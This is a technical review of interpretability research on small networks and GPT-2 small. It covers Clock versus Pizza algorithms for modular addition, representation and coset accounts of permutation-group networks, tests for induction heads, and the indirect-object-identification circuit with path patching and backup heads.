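Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among input pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the score is 0. A score near 1 means the logit hardly depends on the difference.

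Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of a small change in a's embedding with the effect of the same change in b's. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two effects are identical. In the Clock they generally differ, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other.

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
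| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

(The paper gives 99.7 percent in a footnote for the Pizza network's three main circles, and one sentence swaps the names of the two networks.)

Zhong and colleagues also isolated each circle of the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to its logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance. The Clock formula explained about 75 percent, which could look like good support on its own. But the Clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network, because the two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1. Nanda and colleagues reported 95 percent for their main network, which is above that ceiling and so is evidence against that network being a pure Pizza. Their restricted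 loss would not have distinguished the two, because keeping only the waves in a + b averages out the extra factor and turns Pizza logits into Clock logits.

To find where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Networks with a low α mostly learned the Pizza, and those with a high α mostly learned the Clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher α in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

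These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks had embeddings that lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) found grids as well as circles in tiny constant-attention networks trained to add modulo 17. Circles appeared in at most 18 of the 100 runs at each weight decay setting. The networks with circles generalised better than the others, and the one Muşat examined in detail matched the Pizza algorithm.

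### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way of undoing each. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S5, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on S5 and six other groups. They proposed that all these networks use one algorithm, of which the Clock is a special case.

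The algorithm relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the clock hand. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the embeddings store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output weights compute this logit for each candidate c:

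logit of c = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when c = ab. For rotations, the trace equals 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's logit.

Their main S5 network used two of the group's basic representations. These accounted for nearly all of the embeddings, and their traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the MLP's activations that matched ρ(ab) for the larger representation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss.

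Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on S5, and reached a different conclusion. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second, then applies ReLU. Stander and colleagues noticed that these numbers took only a few distinct values, which sorted the permutations into cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 120 permutations fall into five cosets of 24 according to where they send the first object.

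In a typical neuron, the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular position. If the neuron is active, the network can rule out that placement. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together they let the network identify any permutation without multiplying matrices.

Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits this account too. Stander and colleagues proved that, for the subgroups these networks use, the number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the trace. A network that only counts shared cosets would therefore produce logits that look like traces. The table follows their assessment:

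| Observation in S5 networks | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Weights concentrate on a few representations | Fits | Fits |
| Logits correlate with traces | Fits | Fits |
| Removing those weights ruins performance | Fits | Fits |
| Neurons' inputs are constant on cosets | Not predicted | Fits |
| Loss falls when an absolute value replaces ReLU | Not predicted | Fits |

The last effect was a large drop in average loss, from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. In the coset account, a neuron needs to separate zero from all other inputs. An absolute value does this because it is zero only when its input is zero, whereas ReLU also outputs zero for negative inputs.

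### What the verified bounds added

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure missing from both earlier accounts. The matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors. In the representation that S5 networks learn most often (apart from one that only separates odd from even permutations), the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's inputs are projections of such vectors, which makes the inputs constant on cosets and confines them to one representation.

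Their account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one.

Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. They tested these programs on 100 networks trained on S5. Without an explanation, a program has to try all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A good explanation allows shortcuts, but the guarantee gets weaker wherever the network deviates from the explanation. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair.

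The coset explanation's score of zero is weak evidence against it, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything it left unspecified. Their own explanation also failed to give a useful guarantee for about half of the networks. Many of those networks differed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. Yet all 100 networks showed both the concentration on representations and the concentration on cosets, so neither observation would have revealed these differences.

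They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. This was in effect a negative control, and it showed that the interventions can appear to support the coset explanation even when it is false. Opposite results would have counted against the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues obtained lend it little support.

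### A single abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and 10 is the only number in both.

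This does not work directly for a prime modulus such as 113, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25. At frequency 52, they are 67 and 80, so 17 is the only number in both sets.

The abstract algorithm uses a number of random frequencies proportional to log n, where n is the modulus. For each frequency, it has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. It does not specify how the neurons do this.

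McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose the network adds m cosine waves with random frequencies and equal weights, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For modulus 113, a network needs four frequencies to have a 50% chance (ρ = 0.5) of a margin of δ = 0.1, and for a modulus ten times as large it needs six. Experiments by Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, are consistent with this. When they kept only one circle in a trained MLP, it could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

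McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers on prime and composite moduli, using both constant and ordinary attention in the transformers. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy over much of the range of training settings. Deeper transformer layers needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus n, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, which learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these MLPs differ. At the composite modulus 66, networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies, as the account would suggest.

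This reconciles the Clock and the Pizza only at a high level. Both combine a few frequencies to single out the answer, but their logits still depend on a − b to different degrees. The evidence for a link to permutations is weaker, because McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on modular addition. For the permutation group S5, they relied on Stander and colleagues' coset account, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete. They conjecture that their account extends to other groups.

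### Whether the Clock occurs at all

Later that year, largely the same team made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argued that networks with ordinary attention also learn the Pizza's midpoints, and that the Clock does not arise naturally. They trained 703 networks of each architecture to add modulo 59. In both kinds of transformer, the input to a typical first-layer neuron was the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, with nearly equal phases. Together, such neurons encode the midpoint. The Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues showed the same pattern.

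This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it does not show that they are the same. The theorem that rules out the Clock does so by assuming neurons without product terms, so the result's relevance depends on how well real neurons fit that form. According to an appendix, some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contain a wave in a + b. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two groups on average, with a statistical distance of 0.78, compared with 0.03 for where neurons were most active. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the distances small in the text but label the 0.78 a very strong difference in their table. Individual networks overlapped on both of the 2023 measurements, so the difference seems to be one of degree. The training setup also differed from Nanda and colleagues', using 90 percent of the pairs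 instead of 30 and very little weight decay.

Work from 2026 has not settled the disagreement. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still describes the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, though it credits the 2025 account with unifying them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies, which is compatible with the abstract algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces waves.

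### Choosing a measurement on which the accounts differ

Periodic embeddings are also a poor guide to the algorithm outside these small networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found periodic features in Llama-3.1-8B when the model did sums on cycles, such as 12 months or 24 hours. The model first computes the ordinary sum with a base-10 mechanism, then maps the result onto the cycle. It does not use a Clock with a period of 12, which the small networks might lead someone to expect.

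Even a complete search may leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Before analysing the network, a replicator should therefore write down what each rival account predicts and choose a measurement on which the predictions differ. For the Clock and the Pizza, the natural choice is how much the correct logit depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues typically found a distance irrelevance below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock, and they used gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock. These scores overlap between architectures, so it also helps to train several reference networks with constant attention and several with ordinary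 attention.

The right measurement also depends on how specific the claim is. Researchers can show that a network combines a few frequencies by finding those frequencies and removing them, but this test gives the same result for the Clock and the Pizza. To show that the attention layer multiplies its inputs, they have to look for product terms in the values that enter the MLP, before ReLU can create any.

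## Induction heads: a mechanism with a quick test

Testing for induction heads requires only a downloaded language model and a string of random tokens, whereas studying modular addition usually requires training a network. Induction heads also remain a standard example. Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey, on feature extraction, circuits and training dynamics.

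When a token A appears again in a text, an induction head predicts B, the token that followed A earlier. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found such heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and used the weights to work out how the heads operate.

### Two heads in two layers

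Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later gets as far as "Mrs. Durs". If the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then A is "urs" and B is "ley". Two heads produce the prediction:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "ley" attends one position back and writes the identity of that token, "urs", into the residual stream at "ley".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key at each earlier position. Its key at "ley" comes from what the previous-token head wrote there, so it encodes "urs".
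3. At the second "urs", the induction head's query also encodes "urs". The query matches the key at "ley", so the head attends to "ley".
4. The head copies "ley" to its output, which raises the logit of "ley".

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's output goes into another head's keys. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

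A single attention layer can't do this, because its key at "ley" depends only on that token and its position, not on the token before it. One-layer models instead learn skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens where the first can be anywhere earlier in the text. For example, a head might use an earlier "keep" to make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". The same head then also mistakenly makes "bay" more likely after "in". These patterns come from the statistics of the training text, whereas an induction head can repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

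Elhage and colleagues also checked the mechanism in the weights. They multiplied the matrices that determine what each head copies and what it matches, then examined the eigenvalues of the products. Roughly, positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own logits (copying) or attract attention from identical tokens (matching). All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. This check doesn't require running the model on any text, so it supports the known answer independently of the behavioural test.

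Some models have another way to do induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head can find the previous copy of the current token and pass on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. If someone replicating the work can't trace a GPT-2 induction head back to a previous-token head, the reason may be this second mechanism rather than a bug.

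### Testing on repeated random tokens

The standard test runs the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. In ordinary text, a head may attend to an earlier word just because that word often follows the current one. Random tokens remove such regularities, so only the repetition can guide where the head attends.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and compute:

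prefix-matching score = average, over i from 1 to 50, of the attention from position 50 + i to position i + 1

They average this over 1,000 random sequences. A score of 1 means that the head always attends to the token that induction would predict.

The copying score measures how much the head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues convert that output directly into logits, compare the increase in the attended token's logit with the increases for the other tokens in the sequence, and scale the result to between −1 and 1. An ideal induction head scores 1 on both measures (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024).

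The best head's prefix-matching score is the easiest number to check in a first attempt. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. If a replicator's best head in one of these models scores 0.3, the most likely explanation is an error in the code.

The recipe in Olsson and colleagues' appendix can cause such an error. It describes attention to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", but an induction head attends to the token that followed it. The recipe also repeats the sequence four times and averages the attention to all earlier copies. Taken literally, that averaging would limit the score to 0.5, because a head has to divide its attention among up to three copies. Olsson and colleagues report scores as high as 0.94, so they presumably summed the attention across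 copies before averaging. Using only two copies avoids the averaging problem.

Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that did prefix matching on real text scored unusually low on test sequences that lacked a start-of-text token.

### The loss on the first and second copy

The loss tests the whole model instead of one head. No model can predict a uniformly random token, so on the first copy the lowest possible average loss is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens to choose from. This is about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 11.1 for the 65,536 tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models. A trained model will usually have a higher loss, because it assigns most of the probability to tokens that suit ordinary text.

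On the second copy, the loss should fall sharply from the second token onwards. (The first token is still unpredictable, because nothing marks the start of the repetition.) How close it gets to zero depends on the model, but these calculated values give a scale for a 50-token sequence:

| Copy | Model's prediction | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | Equal probability for all 50,000 tokens | 10.8 |
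| Second | Equal probability for the 50 tokens already seen | 3.9 |
| Second | 90% probability for the correct token | 0.1 |

A model could lower its loss by almost seven, to 3.9 (the middle row), by making every earlier token more likely without using the order of the sequence. Only a loss well below 3.9 shows that the model uses the order.

### How much the simple account explains

The two-head account is plausible, and both the weights and the random-token test support it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a more demanding test of such explanations. Any explanation implies that some internal values don't matter, so the researcher applies resample ablation to those values and checks whether performance stays the same.

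In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used web text and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When they replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is the effect that an explanation has to account for:

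share recovered = (0.213 − loss after the replacements) / 0.053

Under the simple hypothesis, the induction heads' query comes only from the current token's embedding, their key only from the previous-token head, and their value (the content they copy) only from the attended token's embedding. The team kept these paths on the real text and took every other input to these heads from the unrelated text. This recovered 35 percent of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

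They then revised the hypothesis five times. The table gives the share recovered when they tested each input separately and all three together:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
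| Leaves the previous-token head and three others intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats those three others as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds common exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behaviour | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account omitted several things that the induction heads use. Many first-layer heads alter a token's representation before the induction heads read it. Matching two tokens in a row, such as "D" and "urs", can also give a stronger signal than matching "urs" alone. And the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. After an apostrophe, for instance, it may skip back to the word before.

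The separate scores of 51, 79 and 90 percent multiply to 36 percent, close to the combined score of 35 percent. In all six rows, the combined score is within two percentage points of the corresponding product. Three fairly good approximations can therefore give a poor result together, so the 35 percent doesn't mean that induction is the wrong idea. The Redwood team had also asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess the simple account's score, and their guesses were roughly right.

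A higher score doesn't always mean a better hypothesis. A hypothesis that every value matters would score 100 percent without explaining anything. The fourth hypothesis recovered 91 percent by exempting four heads from the test. The team preferred the later versions, which scored slightly lower but made more specific claims.

Less demanding tests give higher scores. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood's Adam Scherlis describes replacing single heads' attention patterns with idealised ones in two-layer models. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, an idealised induction pattern recovered about 65 percent, and allowing two-token matches added another 10 percentage points. These tests changed one head's attention at a time, whereas scrubbing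 replaced every input that was irrelevant under the hypothesis.

### The link to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues' main hypothesis was that induction heads might do much more than copy, and be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

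They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes. (One passage puts the change in the small models at 13 billion tokens, but they trained on only about 10 billion, so this is probably a misprint for 1–3 billion.)

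This timing is suggestive, but other kinds of head could have formed in the same period and caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change gives a one-layer model the information that a previous-token head would normally supply. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without it.

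Olsson and colleagues' most direct evidence came from ablating attention heads, which they did only in their small models. In the small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. The researchers suggest that these ablations harmed ordinary prediction and so left more for the context to improve.

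These ablations can also make a previous-token head look unimportant even when induction depends on it. Olsson and colleagues first recorded every attention pattern, then set one head's output to zero while forcing all the heads to keep their recorded patterns. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where the induction head attends, and the recorded patterns preserve that effect even after the previous-token head's output is set to zero.

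The paper's six lines of evidence differ in kind and in the models they cover:

| Evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes |
| Changing the keys changes when in-context learning appears | Intervention on the architecture | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small models only |
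| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | Large models |
| The weights show how induction works | Mechanistic | Mainly small models without MLPs |
| Large and small models develop similarly | Analogy | Large models |

The causal evidence was strong for small attention-only models, but the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rested mainly on correlation, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged.

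### Few-shot learning in larger models

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) provided early evidence of a connection to induction heads. In a model with 66 billion parameters, it found that heads that mattered little for the tasks it tested also had low prefix-matching scores.

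Yin and Steinhardt found that this correlation can mislead. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, patched the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 percent of heads on each measure hardly overlapped. But function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

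When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. They then repeated the ablation but spared the top function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, ablating induction heads and ablating function vector heads had similar effects.

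The choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues. Measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also saw some induction heads become function vector heads during training, but never the reverse.

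Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried strengthening the mechanism instead of removing it. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short repeated sequences, using the same amount of compute as for models trained only on ordinary text. Induction scores went up, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. On tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on ordinary text.

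Removing the top induction heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and models trained only on ordinary text had the largest relative drop. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result, but some of the removed heads may also have acted as function vector heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more.

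Even on copying, a high score doesn't guarantee a large ablation effect. *Reading Without a Reader* zero-ablated the top induction head in each model and measured performance on a synthetic copying task. In OPT-125M, the effect was 9.57 standard deviations compared with ablating 24 random heads. It was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models, possibly because several heads contribute to copying there. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP from the same layer hurt performance more than removing the head, with a change in score of 2.16 compared with 1.41.

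### What a head does on other text

A high score on random tokens shows that a head can do induction, but it may do something else on a real task. One head in Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model scored 0.85 for prefix matching and only 0.20 for copying. On text in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head scored 0.94 for prefix matching, but on lists of labelled word pairs it attended to earlier pairs of the same type, such as a month and an animal, even when the words differed. In the IOI circuit, induction heads signal the position of the repeated name instead of directly predicting the next word.

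The random-token test is therefore a good way to check code and find candidate heads. To show that a head matters for a particular task, researchers need to ablate it on that task's own prompts and compare the effect with that of ablating random heads. They should also check whether the head has a second role that could explain the effect, as Yin and Steinhardt's experiment shows.

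## Indirect object identification: a circuit in a real language model

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small are among its five strongest induction heads on repeated random tokens. They also help the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ordinary induction doesn't help here, because at the second "John" it would predict "went", the word after the first "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains what these two heads contribute and identifies 24 others that take part.

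### The prompts

Each prompt contains two names. The subject (John) appears twice, and the indirect object (Mary) appears once and is the right answer. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a hand-made list of common places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts. In the table, "…" stands for the two names, which can come in either order.

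| Opening | After the subject's second mention | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Then, / After / After the lunch, / Afterwards, … went to the [place] | gave a [object] to | 4 |
| Then, … had a lot of fun at the [place] | gave a [object] to | 1 |
| While … were working at / were commuting to the [place] | gave a [object] to | 2 |
| Then, … were working at the [place] | decided to give a [object] to | 1 |
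| Then, … were thinking about going to the [place] | wanted to give a [object] to | 1 |
| When … got a [object] at the [place] | decided to give it to / decided to give the [object] to | 2 |
| The [place] … went to had a [object] | gave it to | 1 |
| Friends … found a [object] at the [place] | gave it to | 1 |
| Then, … had a long argument (two punctuations, both with "afterwards") | said to | 2 |

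The usual example about Mary and John is not quite one of the 15. The closest template begins with "After" instead of "When".

The comparison prompts use the same templates with three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over these three-name prompts. Averaging over the ordinary prompts would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would preserve that information. They averaged separately for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

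Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was only 49 percent, so around half of the probability went to words that were neither name.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly this.

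### Path patching

Activation patching shows that a head matters but not how its effect reaches the output. An early head might write to the logits directly or change what a later head attends to. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests the direct connection from a sending head to a receiver, such as the queries of a later head. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on the matching three-name prompt, and store every head's output from both.
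2. Run the ordinary prompt again with the sending head's output from the three-name prompt, while holding every other head at its original output. Record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the ordinary prompt once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally. Measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through any of them. The MLPs still respond, so the "direct" path includes any changes in their outputs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sending head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

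### From the logits back to the names

They began at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had just found. This gave seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the right name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the subject |
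| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the subject's second mention to its first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second mention to the token after the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Write the subject's identity at the token after it |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

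Patching the direct path to the logits caused a large drop for only three heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. These heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.59 from the last position in the prompt. To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, applied the head's output weights as if it attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95 percent, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

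Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect, so patching them raised the logit difference. Their copy score was 98 percent when the sign of their output was reversed, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

**S-inhibition heads.** The name movers need to attend to Mary and not to John. When the team patched the paths into the name movers' queries, four heads had notably large effects. These heads attend mainly to John's second mention, with an average attention of 0.51, and their output makes the name movers attend less to his first mention.

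They pass on two kinds of information: which name to avoid (the token signal) and where its first mention is (the position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which the names were random or had swapped places. The table gives the resulting logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
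|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six values fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and token is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. So position has more than twice the effect of the name itself. With both signals inverted, the model favors "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary".

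**Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.** The S-inhibition heads never attend to the subject's first mention, so they must get its position from other heads. Patching the paths into their values identified the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to the token just after the first "John". The induction heads rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, as in the standard induction mechanism.

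Wang and colleagues found that patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect. In this task, the induction heads therefore serve mainly to indicate a position. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads do this and, for lack of time, did not check the copying and matching in their weights.

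The team found the remaining three heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, by examining the paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys. Their attention is more diffuse, and the team called them "fuzzy".

A replicator can check several classes of heads without IOI prompts. On repeated random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 have the two highest scores for attending to the previous token, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 are among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token.

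The circuit covers only attention heads, and researchers leave every MLP running when they test it. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the others does little, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1. So the MLPs contribute to this task in ways the circuit doesn't describe.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now supplied the name. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2 percent and belonged to no other class, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

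The eight backup name movers behave in different ways. Four act much like name movers even in the intact model. Of the other four, heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the subject, and 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, an 11 percent drop, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Anyone replicating the experiment should therefore expect a small drop, but not exactly 5 percent. To confirm that the backup heads' response preserved the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell by about another 0.6. *ObserverBench* also reproduced the backup behaviour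 by ablating whole groups of heads.

Backup heads make IOI a hard test for any method that scores one component at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that such a method can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because neither has any effect while the model is intact. Their method measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 percent for guessing.

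As a negative control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, and used each in place of the name movers. The method then ranked the backups worse than chance, at about 40 percent. This is good evidence that the method responds to which heads are removed and not just to the amount of damage.

### Copy suppression and later accounts of self-repair

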